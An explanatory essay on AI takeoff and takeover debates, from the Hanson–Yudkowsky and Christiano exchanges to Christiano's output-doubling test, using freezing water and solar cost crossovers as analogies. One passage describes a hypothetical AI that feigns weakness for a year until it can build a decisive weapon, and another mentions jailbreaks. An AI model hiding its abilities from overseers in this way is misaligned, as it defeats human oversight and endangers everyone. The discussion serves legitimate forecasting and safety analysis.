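# Technological tipping points and AI takeover: the phase transition model, freezing water and the solar cost crossover

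## The idea that one threshold could transform the world

A technological tipping point is a stage at which a technology that has improved gradually starts to change the world much faster than before. Several writers expect artificial intelligence to reach one. They think AI systems will get better year by year until they pass some level of ability, and will soon afterwards transform the economy, the pace of science and perhaps the control of the planet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a small further change has a much larger effect than the same change has elsewhere.

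The disagreement goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in front of thousands of blog readers. Scott Alexander recounts the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, where gears led to the steam engine, the steam engine led to the railroad, and nobody could name the moment when industrialization happened. Yudkowsky expected the step from human-like AI to vastly superhuman AI to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over the gradualist side. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that searches the history of technology for clues about AI, also argue against expecting a jump.

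### The case for a threshold, and the case against

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest form of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, but deny that this should comfort anyone. Their example is a pile of uranium, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. If an average of just under one of these splits another atom, the reaction dies out. If the average is just over one, the reaction grows exponentially. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly from below one to above it, without anything new happening to any single atom.

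Steve Newman makes the same point with the example of a virus in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*. An outbreak dies out at 0.9 new infections per patient but can spread through a population at 1.1. Starting from 100 cases, the twentieth round of infection produces about 12 new cases at the lower rate (100 × 0.9²⁰) and about 670 at the higher one. One new infection per patient is a feedback threshold, the point above which a self-reinforcing process grows faster and faster and below which it fades or slows. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind the feedback of systems building smarter systems.

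They also allow for other routes. Several abilities might each have to be good enough before the whole system works. An AI with poor long-term memory, for example, might seem limited until someone fixes the memory and its other abilities suddenly become useful. Their main evidence that intelligence has such thresholds is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise built much like it. They do not claim to know where the threshold for AI lies. A model a few times larger might cross it, or crossing it might take a new design and a decade of research.

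Newman proposes adaptability as the threshold. He argues that earlier inventions fitted only some uses, so people whose work a machine took over could move to work that no machine did yet. They could no longer do this once AI learned new jobs faster than people could retrain. He expects such AI, combined with capable robots and better materials and manufacturing, to matter as much as the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, and thinks regulation and other bottlenecks would only delay it. A reader commented under the essay that AI has not been improving this way. When a model could not read his father's handwritten documents, he said, no retraining helped, and the family had to wait for a newer model that could. The newer model's success looks like a gain in general ability, but Newman's threshold depends on AI picking up new work on the spot, which greater ability need not bring.

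Christiano (2018) disagreed in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the proposed reasons for a jump and finds none of them convincing, though it leaves the question open. One of those reasons is that a finished AGI could be copied onto many computers at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of any software. A new audio player spreads to millions of machines, and on each of them it replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could start one. AI Impacts answers the argument from feedback loops similarly, noting that they are common and that very few ever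 grow fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.

Writers disagree about how much the fear of takeover depends on a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares say it depends very little on one. Their argument requires only that AI keeps improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people. Thresholds matter to them because they shorten the time left to act. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, also thought a takeover could happen without any step change, but considered it less likely.

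### Freezing water and cheap solar power

A steady cause need not have a steady effect. A glass of water cooled from 20 degrees Celsius to 1 degree stays liquid, but a little below zero it can turn to ice. Physicists call such a change of a material's state at a definite temperature or pressure a phase transition, and writers on AI have borrowed the term. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an introduction to the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, describes AGI, on the view that it will arrive suddenly, as a "phase change". In the water example, temperature is the control variable, which changes smoothly, and the share of water frozen is the outcome variable, which may change abruptly in response.

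Solar power is an economic example. Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* reports that each doubling of the world's installed panels cut their price by about 20 percent. Its author coined the phrase "solar singularity" in 2015 for the point where solar undercuts fossil fuels and becomes the default choice for new power plants. This is a cost crossover, the point at which a new technology becomes cheaper than the one it competes with. The threshold depends on the comparison with a rival, so it moves if the rival gets cheaper too, and nothing about the panel itself changes when it is crossed. Newman's threshold has the same form, with human workers as the rival, whereas the uranium pile of Yudkowsky and Soares would run away whether or not any competitor existed. Evidence that cost crossovers happen is therefore not evidence that runaway feedback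 happens.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that AI will change the world suddenly may mean that some measure of progress will jump, that a smooth cause will have a sharp effect, that change will be fast, or that it will come soon. Each of these can be true without the others.

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes a measure of progress well above what the past trend predicted, and sizes it by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. If a score had been rising by 40 points a year and one new system adds 200, the discontinuity is worth five years. Chess program ratings made a jump of about that size in 2007, but it had little left to transform because programs had already passed the world champion Garry Kasparov, after about four decades of beating steadily better players, according to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*.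 The definition also excludes the first appearance of a thing, because we learn little from the fact that, for example, the number of scooters of a given brand went from zero to one.

A sharp effect of a smooth cause is different from a discontinuity in technological progress, and nuclear weapons show how easily the two get mixed up. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. This is one of the largest known discontinuities. It came from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different strength with nothing in between, and not from a pile of uranium going critical, which is the analogy Yudkowsky draws. Grace estimates that even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over the seven years after the discovery of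 fission, those years would still have contained about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. So the bomb's place in the history of explosives gives no reason to expect a similar leap from AI, even if the pile turns out to be a good model of self-improvement.

Change can also be fast without a jump or a threshold. Bacteria that double every hour can stay invisible in a dish for a day or two and then cover it within hours, though their growth rate never changes. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away but the slope is still too steep to ski safely. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. *Preparing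 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also envisages a century of technological progress in a few years, without requiring a break in any curve.

The date AGI arrives is independent of how suddenly it arrives, so correctly predicting the year would not show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines a future in which AGI comes early and by gradual steps. Newman holds nearly the opposite view, that AI will cross a dramatic threshold, but in "a matter of decades" rather than imminently.

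### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test based on world output that could settle the dispute about speed. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3 percent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has known, and Christiano's point is that people would live through and notice it before anything more extreme began.

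Yudkowsky rejects the view behind the test. In the written exchange of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly ends the world. He argues that moderately powerful AI may barely raise economic output, because regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road and delay a vaccine that took a day to design. He grants that every breakthrough has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet it produced next to no power. He also asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

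The test has its own weakness. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may improve gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to show up until very late. A reply beneath it, evidently by Christiano, takes the simplest case and assumes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1 and the total from about 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output makes this a full doubling, so takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI reaches half of human output, and with human output flat, the total grew only about 50 percent over the preceding four years. Takeoff then counts as fast,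 although AI output grew at a steady exponential rate in both cases.

The reply's writer had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30 percent to 40–50 percent, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary, and gave the truly abrupt scenarios less than 10 percent. The test is therefore a limited measure of speed, and it does not show whether anyone crossed a threshold.

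### One curve, two appearances

Alexander uses a hypothetical AI to show why both sides can look at the same history and disagree. The AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about progress on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Someone later finds the right measure and sees that the rate of progress never changed.

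On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, this AI's progress is a straight line. On an ordinary scale, the AI gains 134 points in the last year and 44 in the year before. Because its score triples each year, the latest year always accounts for two thirds of all progress ever made. Whether the last year contains a discontinuity depends on how one extends the past trend. Someone who expected another tripling would find no discontinuity, while someone who expected another 44 points would find about three years of progress in one. AI Impacts concedes that this choice takes judgment. If the question is only whether the machine is smarter than nearly everybody, the answer changes from no to yes within the year on either scale.

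The numbers are an illustration, since real IQ scores rank people against each other and cannot meaningfully triple. But the example weakens the common inference that progress that looks smooth on a graph will feel smooth to people living through it. Alexander adds a case in which an AI's visible behavior would mislead even people with a good measure of ability. The AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy is to feign weakness for a year. Observers would see a lull and then a catastrophe, although the AI's abilities had risen steadily.

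### What a fair test has to specify

To test the threshold idea, one has to specify which variable changes smoothly, which one jumps, and how long the jump takes in calendar time. Existing versions are weakest on the variables. Newman names adaptability but gives no scale for it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can tell how near the threshold is. Until that changes, a sudden event can count as evidence for the idea, but any number of years without one can't count as evidence against it.

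Calendar time needs separate treatment because people take days or months to react, whether progress is smooth or sudden. A textbook by CeSIA, which likewise separates the speed of takeoff from its continuity, gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Developers now find these after release and fix them in the next version. A smooth rise in ability over a few weeks could remove that chance to fix them, just as a jump would, while a ten-year discontinuity in chess ratings would not affect it.

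## How water freezes, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Physicists know which variable changes smoothly when water freezes, which one jumps, and how long the jump takes. For a glass of water to freeze, ice has to become more stable than liquid water, a first crystal has to form, and heat has to leave the glass. These three conditions follow different rules and are easy to confuse when discussing AI.

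### Why ice is the stable form below 0 °C

At a given temperature and pressure, a substance tends toward the form with the lowest free energy. Free energy is G = H − TS, where H is the heat content, T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and S is the entropy, a measure of how many ways the molecules can be arranged. Ice has a lower heat content than liquid water because its molecules are bound more tightly, but it also has a lower entropy because they can't move about as freely. Since S is multiplied by T, entropy matters more at higher temperatures, so warm water is liquid. At 0 °C, or 273 kelvin, ice and liquid water have equal free energies. Below that temperature, ice has the lower free energy, so water tends to freeze.

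The free energies of ice and liquid water both change smoothly through 0 °C, and so does the gap between them. One degree below freezing, the gap is only about 1.2 kilojoules per kilogram, less than a third of the energy needed to warm the same water by one degree. Freezing is abrupt because the form with less free energy switches from liquid to ice where the curves cross, not because the molecules themselves change.

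### The first crystal

Water can stay liquid below 0 °C because forming a very small ice crystal raises the free energy. Each unit of the crystal's volume lowers the free energy by Δg, and each unit of its surface, where ice and liquid fit together badly, raises it by γ. A spherical crystal of radius r therefore changes the free energy by 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg. The surface term is larger when r is small and the volume term is larger when r is big, so the total rises to a peak at the critical radius, r = 2γ/Δg, and then falls. The height of this peak, 16πγ³/(3Δg²), is called the nucleation barrier. Crystals smaller than the critical radius tend to melt, and larger ones tend to grow. Nucleation is the formation of the first crystal that gets past the peak, and in pure water only the random motion of molecules can cause it.

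Δg is zero at 0 °C and grows roughly in proportion to the cooling below that, so the barrier is infinite at the freezing point and falls to about a quarter when the cooling doubles. Sanz, Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation*, put balls of ice into simulated water and looked for the temperature at which each ball was critical, neither growing nor melting. About 15 degrees below melting, the critical crystal had nearly 8,000 molecules and the barrier was about 500 times k_BT, the energy scale of a molecule's random motion. About 35 degrees below, the crystal had 600 molecules and the barrier was about 85 times k_BT. The chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with its height. The team calculated that at less than 20 degrees below melting, all the water on Earth would not produce one critical crystal in the age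 of the universe.

Laboratories can measure the rate at which ice crystals form in pure water only between about −34 and −40 °C. According to Sanz and colleagues, cooling across those six degrees raises the rate from roughly 10⁴ to 10¹⁴ new crystals per cubic meter per second. A droplet 0.05 millimeters across would on average stay liquid for about half a century at the warm end and about 0.15 seconds at the cold end. No free energies cross in this range. The rate changes smoothly with temperature, but so steeply that it acts as a threshold in practice. Some of the thresholds people propose for AI could well be of this kind.

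Most water freezes sooner because it touches something solid. According to Zhou and Piaggi (2025), in *Molecular mechanism of ice nucleation on feldspar*, pure water can stay liquid down to about −38 °C, whereas some particles start ice at −2 °C. Feldspar, a common mineral found in airborne dust, is one of the main seeds of ice in the atmosphere. In Zhou and Piaggi's simulations, one feldspar surface arranged the nearby water much as ice does and lowered the effective γ by around 30 percent. Because the barrier is proportional to the cube of γ, this cuts it to about a third (0.7³ = 0.34). A seed lowers the barrier to a change that the temperature already favors, without making the water any colder.

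### Latent heat, and why a pond freezes slowly

Water molecules give off latent heat when they join an ice crystal, and this heat must be removed for freezing to continue. Freezing a kilogram of water at 0 °C releases about 334 kilojoules. Cooling a kilogram of liquid water by one degree removes 4.18 kilojoules, so freezing it takes about as much cooling as bringing it down from 80 °C to 0 °C. The water stays at 0 °C while it freezes.

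Suppose a pond at 0 °C loses 100 watts per square meter to the winter air. A layer of ice one centimeter thick weighs about 9 kilograms per square meter and releases about 3,060 kilojoules as it forms. At that rate of heat loss, the layer takes about eight and a half hours to form. The next centimeter takes longer because the ice insulates the water beneath it.

The frozen share of the pond jumps from zero to 100% at 0 °C when plotted against temperature. Plotted against the heat removed, it rises in a straight line, and plotted against time, it follows a curve that may stretch over weeks. Freezing can therefore be gradual even though it happens at a single temperature, so a forecast that AI has a freezing point would not be enough to predict how many years the transition would take.

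### Supercooling

Liquid water below 0 °C is supercooled. *When water freezes before it solidifies* (2012) reports an experiment in which drops on a cold surface cooled from 0 to −10 °C without freezing. Once a crystal forms in supercooled water, only part of the water freezes quickly.

When a kilogram of liquid water at −20 °C starts to freeze, the growing ice releases latent heat, which warms the mixture until it reaches 0 °C and the rapid growth stops. Warming the kilogram by 20 degrees takes 4.18 × 20 = 84 kilojoules, and freezing all of it would release 334, so about a quarter of the water freezes in this fast stage (84/334 = 0.25). The rest freezes only as fast as the surroundings carry heat away, as in the pond. *Cascade Freezing of Supercooled Water Droplet Collectives* (2019) reports that in a small drop the fast stage takes about a hundredth of a second and turns the drop from clear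 to cloudy, while the slow stage takes several seconds. In *Study on Dynamic Solidification of Digital Droplets and Random Behaviors* (2024), the slow stage lasted between 1 and 100 seconds. *A maximum-entropy approach to the adiabatic freezing of a supercooled liquid* (2013) explains that the two stages are distinct only if the crystal grows much faster than heat can escape.

The whole kilogram would freeze at once only if it were supercooled by about 80 degrees. Pure water freezes by itself at about −38 °C, so the fast stage can never freeze much more than half of it. Still, supercooling is the case in which a small trigger releases a large stored change. A speck of dust can turn a quarter of a kilogram of water to ice almost immediately. The water cools gradually beforehand, which a thermometer would show even though the water looks the same throughout.

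When one supercooled drop freezes, it can also set off freezing in others nearby. The *Cascade Freezing* experiment filmed ten such drops lying close together. One froze, warmed suddenly and evaporated much faster, and its neighbors then froze in sequence.

### Other kinds of transition

Freezing is a first-order transition, in which the outcome variable jumps and both forms can exist side by side at the threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarizes the textbook contrast with a continuous transition, in which the outcome variable grows from zero without a jump and fluctuations become very large near the threshold. Iron that cools through about 770 °C becomes magnetic in this way, faintly at first and then strongly. This transition has a definite threshold but no latent heat, and the iron cannot be supercooled past the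 threshold and then made magnetic by a seed.

A smooth crossover has no definite threshold. At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100 °C and expands to about 1,600 times its volume. Above about 220 atmospheres, heated water gradually thins into something like steam without boiling. Whether the change is abrupt or gradual therefore depends on a second variable, pressure.

These differences affect how much warning people would get. Large fluctuations precede a continuous transition, and a crossover is visible while it happens because it is spread over a range. Supercooled water gives hardly any sign that it is about to freeze. Writers on AI who say only "phase transition" don't specify which of these they expect. In a comment on an essay about exponential growth by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, a reader objected that phase transitions have nothing to do with the rate of change. He wrote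 that they occur when "the rules of coordination shift discontinuously" although the underlying variable changes continuously, and he identified them with symmetry breaking. Kelly agreed and added that one could come "any day now". The reader was right about rates, but his definition is too narrow, because boiling is a first-order transition even though liquid water and steam have the same symmetry. Kelly's "any day now" is not yet a forecast, because neither he nor the reader named a variable that anyone could watch.

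First-order transitions also show hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its past as well as on the present value of the control variable. At −10 °C, water that has cooled from room temperature may still be liquid, while ice that has warmed from −20 °C is solid. This carries over to AI quite well. A firm might dismiss its translators and use AI when the price falls to some level, then not rehire them when the price rises back to that level. If the change to an AI economy has hysteresis, cutting computing power to last year's amount would not restore last year's economy. Researchers could test this on a small scale wherever AI prices rise again.

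Only large systems have sharp thresholds. The free-energy gap between ice and liquid grows with the number of molecules, and in a small cluster it is small compared with the energy of the molecules' random motion. If one ignores its surface, a cluster of 100 molecules would switch back and forth between the two forms, with odds of about three to one for liquid at 1 °C and about three to one for ice at −1 °C. With 10,000 molecules, the same shift in odds happens between 0.01 °C and −0.01 °C. In a gram of water, the temperature range is far too narrow to measure.

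A large system changes abruptly as a whole only if its parts affect each other. The drops in a cloud contain different particles, so they freeze at different temperatures. Each drop freezes abruptly, but the share of frozen drops rises gradually as the cloud cools. An economy may be more like the cloud than the glass. AI could take over one occupation after another, each within a year or two, and its overall share of work would still rise smoothly unless change in one occupation set off change in the next, as freezing does in the row of drops.

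### What would play each part in AI

An overhang is a build-up of unused potential that people can release quickly once they supply a missing piece. It is the natural counterpart of supercooling, and the other elements of freezing also have possible counterparts in AI.

| In freezing water | Candidate in AI | What one would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Computing power, or general ability | Computing power is easy to count, but ability has no agreed scale |
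| Free energy of liquid and of ice | Cost of a job done by people and by AI | Both costs, for each kind of job |
| Share of water frozen | Share of work that AI does | Hours or wages |
| Seed | A missing component, such as long-term memory | The gain when someone adds it to an existing system |
| Latent heat | Factories, experiments, permits and retraining | How much the change requires, and how fast people can supply it |
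| Supercooling | An overhang of hardware or knowledge | What existing machines could do with a better method |

The seed and the supercooling are most informative when considered together. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* considers two ways in which AI could jump without improving itself. Systems just short of human level might be like a machine with missing gears, or a hardware overhang might allow a rapid gain soon after the first human-level system. Water needs both a seed and supercooling to freeze suddenly, since a seed of ice melts in water at 1 °C and supercooled water stays liquid without a seed. Someone who uses this comparison to predict a sudden jump in AI therefore has to argue both that the potential already exists and that one small thing is holding it back. Researchers can partly check this by adding a new component to an old AI model on the same hardware and measuring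 the gain.

The comparison with freezing also suggests when an overhang will not build up. Deep supercooling requires clean water. Where good seeds are plentiful, ice starts near −2 °C, before the water has supercooled much. AI looks more like dirty water, because thousands of researchers try every promising idea. Christiano's argument that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first leads to a similar conclusion. But the seeds have to be the right kind. Zhou and Piaggi simulated 13 feldspar surfaces and found that only one was good at starting ice, and it was not the one that earlier researchers had singled out. If AGI depends on one unusual idea, many people working on other ideas would leave most of the overhang in place.

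The most important disagreement is over latent heat. *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to believe in a bottleneck that people can remove only slowly. It would have to allow impressive AI on the way to AGI but prevent superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. The author cannot think of such a bottleneck. The post also predicts a "neuroscience overhang", in which researchers who understand in outline how the brain figures things out will be able to draw on 100,000 papers that describe it in detail.

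Being unable to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, though it is fair to ask what it would be. Before the chemist Joseph Black measured latent heat in the early 1760s, people generally thought that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to melt completely. The neuroscience overhang is also much vaguer than supercooling. A physicist can calculate that 20 degrees of supercooling will produce about a quarter of a kilogram of ice per kilogram of water, but nobody knows how to calculate how much machine ability a set of papers would produce.

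A scenario in Newman's Second Thoughts essay gives a rough idea of how long the slow stage might last in the physical economy. Ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. Their number doubles every year until 2065 and every six months after that, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The construction takes twenty years even with no permits to obtain and no workers to retrain.

The scenario also shows where the comparison with water breaks down. A crystal past its critical size grows without further help, but the heat it releases soon stops the rapid growth, and the ice on a pond slows the freezing underneath. The takeoff that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would instead speed itself up, as a chain reaction or an epidemic does, for example when robots build more robots. So the calculation that only a quarter of the water freezes at once can't be carried over to AI. An overhang might allow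 a jump of limited size and then leave progress waiting on some slow ingredient, but if the resulting AI can supply that ingredient faster, the wait shortens.

The comparisons in the remaining rows of the table are mostly illustrative. Temperature is a single number, and at ordinary pressure it determines whether ice or liquid water is the stable form. AI ability has many dimensions, and two models trained with the same computing power can differ widely. Comparing costs may predict what one employer will do, but no known quantity corresponds to free energy for a whole society. The term "phase transition" needs care even in the study of neural networks, where the mathematics comes closest to physics. Hong and Hong report a caution from Bahri and colleagues that the term is a metaphor there because deep learning operates far from equilibrium. Water also has nothing that corresponds to an AI's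 goals, which affect whether a powerful AI would try to take control.

### Whether AI needs a known freezing point

AI has no measured law or known threshold to match those for freezing water, so one could object that the comparison sounds like physics but lacks its content. The reply is that a threshold can exist before people can locate it, just as water froze at 0 °C long before anyone had a thermometer. Yudkowsky and Soares note on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even for the human brain, nobody can say whether communication, abstract concepts or something else carried it over the threshold.

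Simulations of ice give this reply some support, because theory alone does not predict water's melting point very well either. One of the two standard models of water that Sanz and colleagues used melts at −21 °C (252 K). The other melts within about a degree of the true value, but its makers designed it to do so. The model that Zhou and Piaggi trained on quantum-mechanical calculations melts at 35 °C (308 K). Freezing rates are even harder to predict. Sanz and colleagues mention two groups that calculated how fast ice forms in the same simulated water, 55 degrees below its freezing point, and got answers that differed by a factor of a million.

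People know the freezing point of water from watching water freeze, rather than from a theory, so the lack of a theory that locates AI's threshold is only weak evidence against one. The lack of observations is more serious. Experimenters can freeze thousands of drops and vary their temperature, size and dust content, but nobody has observed an AI takeoff. The reply about the thermometer shows that a hidden threshold is possible, but not how likely it is, because the same reply could be made if there were no threshold. AI Impacts judges the likelihood by starting from the rate at which technologies in general have jumped, which it considers extremely low, and asking for a specific reason to think a jump is more likely with AI.

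## What happened when solar power became cheaper than grid electricity

In many countries, solar power has gone from one of the most expensive sources of electricity to one of the cheapest. Its cost fell by 89 percent between 2010 and 2025. Good records exist of how much solar capacity people built before and after it became cheaper than its competitors, and these can show how suddenly a market reacts to a cost crossover.

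### What "cheaper" means

A solar farm spends nearly all its money before it produces any electricity, whereas a gas plant buys fuel throughout its life. To compare them, analysts use the levelized cost of electricity, the constant price at which a plant would just pay for itself:

LCOE = [Σ (Iₜ + Mₜ + Fₜ)/(1 + r)ᵗ] / [Σ Eₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ]

Here Iₜ is the investment in year t, Mₜ the upkeep, Fₜ the fuel, Eₜ the electricity produced, and r the yearly return that lenders and investors require. The factor (1 + r)ᵗ makes later years count for less.

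*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the annual survey by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reports that the average large solar project cost $667 per kilowatt to install and ran at 16 percent of full power over the year, producing about 1,400 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt. If the panels last 25 years, upkeep costs $13 per kilowatt a year and investors want a 5 percent return, repaying the investment takes $47 per kilowatt a year. The electricity then costs about $43 per megawatt-hour, close to the survey's average of $44. If investors want 10 percent, electricity from the same project costs $62.

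The date when solar power becomes cheaper than grid electricity depends on financing costs as well as technology. Dardour and colleagues estimate that national conditions such as interest rates and inflation explain 56 percent of the variation in financing costs, while the choice of technology explains 24 percent. In 2025 the installed cost of solar fell by about 6 percent, but its levelized cost did not change, mainly because capital became more expensive.

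Grid parity also depends on who is buying. A household compares rooftop panels with the retail price, which includes wires, taxes and the supplier's overheads. Rooftop solar matched that price for German households around 2012. A power company that needs a new plant compares solar with a new coal or gas plant, which is a harder test because it leaves out the cost of delivery. The owner of a working gas plant has already paid for it, so they compare solar with only the cost of fuel and upkeep. The price of solar usually has to fall furthest to beat that figure, and the owner has no reason to close the plant until it does.

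In 2025, 91 percent of new large solar projects were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. A year earlier, the average solar project was 41 percent cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). Average solar costs range from $35 per megawatt-hour in India and $36 in China to $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany. Electricity from new gas plants costs about $53 in the United States and close to $100 in Germany, so the average solar farm is cheaper than new gas in Germany but not in the United States, even though American solar costs slightly less than German solar.

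Changes in the price of competing power sources can bring solar's crossover closer or push it further away. In the United States, a shortage of gas turbines, due partly to demand from data centers, has roughly doubled the capital cost of a new gas plant. This brings solar closer to the crossover there, even without better panels.

### The learning curve

Swanson's law is a rule of thumb that solar panel prices fall 20 percent with each doubling of capacity. By this rule, the price after n doublings is P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ. Halving the price takes about 3.1 doublings, because 0.8^3.1 ≈ 0.5. If capacity doubles every three years, the price falls about 7 percent a year and halves in a little over nine years.

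If two towns have the same sunshine and interest rates, but grid power costs 50 percent more in one of them, that town reaches its crossover 1.8 doublings earlier (0.8^1.8 = 0.67), or about 5.5 years. If power from the most expensive grid in the world costs three times as much as power from the cheapest, about 15 years separate the first crossover from the last. A single falling price therefore produces a long series of local crossovers. The series lasts longer when the price falls more slowly or the local alternatives differ more in price.

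Swanson's law is much less exact than its arithmetic suggests. Panel prices fell by 90 percent between 2015 and 2024, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the yearly review by the energy research group Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). World solar output rose 8.4-fold in that time. If output is a fair stand-in for capacity, this is about three doublings, and the law predicts that prices should only have halved. Part of the difference comes from a drop of about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to Chinese manufacturers having built so many factories that they were selling at close to cost. But prices had already fallen by roughly 70 percent between 2015 and 2022, when the law predicts a fall of about 40 percent.

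The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, quoted in UnHerd, estimates that the price falls 24 to 28 percent per doubling. At 28 percent, the price halves in a little over six years instead of nine. Someone who predicted a crossover in 2015 could therefore have had the right model and still been wrong by several years.

The learning curve contains a feedback loop, since lower prices increase sales and higher sales reduce prices. The strength of the loop depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Under Swanson's law, the price is proportional to C^(−0.32), where C is the capacity built so far. If a 1 percent price cut raises yearly purchases by ε percent, yearly purchases are proportional to C^(0.32ε). Growth is exponential when 0.32ε equals one, or when ε is about 3.1. The percentage growth rate rises over time if ε is above this feedback threshold and falls if ε is below it. The threshold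 does not depend on the price of coal, so a country could pass its cost crossover while the loop was too weak to sustain exponential growth, or pass the feedback threshold while every panel was still subsidized.

### The world curve has no kink

Solar output rose from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, and its share of the world's electricity rose from 1.1 to 8.7 percent. Around the middle of that decade, solar became cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants in much of the world. Growth was fast throughout the decade, whereas a change of regime at the crossover should have produced modest growth before it and much faster growth after it. Fulghum and colleagues report that growth averaged 27 percent a year and never fell below 21 percent. The 30 percent growth in 2025 was the highest in eight years, but well within ordinary variation for an industry that had been doubling every three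 years.

The growth rate of solar power hardly changed when it became cheaper than grid electricity, partly because subsidies had paid for panels long before they could compete on price. Buyers' motive shifted from policy to cost, but the growth curve alone would not show that shift.

A second reason is that power plants last for decades. If a country with constant demand and plants that each run for 30 years began replacing every retired plant with solar farms, solar's share of new construction would go from zero to 100 percent overnight. But its share of electricity would rise by only about 3.3 points a year and take 15 years to reach half. The contrast is similar but milder worldwide. Solar met 75 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, while its share of all electricity rose by less than two points. Coal plants generated 13 percent more in 2025 than in 2015, although their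 share fell from 39 to 33 percent. Whether solar has "tipped" therefore depends on whether the outcome variable is what people build or what they use.

As solar's share of electricity grows, each new solar farm becomes less valuable. All the panels in a region produce at the same time, so midday electricity becomes cheap while evening electricity stays expensive. Hungary, which has the largest solar share of any country, got 91 percent of its electricity from the sun at 1 p.m. on an average day in June 2025. Several European markets have had midday prices below zero, and grid operators in Chile have had to leave a growing amount of solar and wind power unused. In India, coal still met more than three quarters of the growth in demand between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Levelized cost doesn't reflect these differences in value because it is an average cost per kilowatt-hour, regardless of when the electricity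 is produced.

Batteries are starting to remove the limit. Fulghum and colleagues report that the price of battery packs for power storage fell by 45 percent in 2025. Batteries installed that year could move about 14 percent of the world's new solar output to other hours. The share was 53 percent in Australia and 76 percent in Chile. In the Australian market, evening electricity prices in the last quarter of 2025 were less than half those of a year before.

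This is another cost crossover, for solar power that is available around the clock. At sunny sites its cost has fallen from over $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to between $54 and $82, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The same article gives costs of $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and more than $100 for new gas plants worldwide. Solar compares less well in countries with cheap gas, and even the best sites in the world only just match an American gas plant. But sunny regions will account for 80 percent of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast cited by Fulghum and colleagues.

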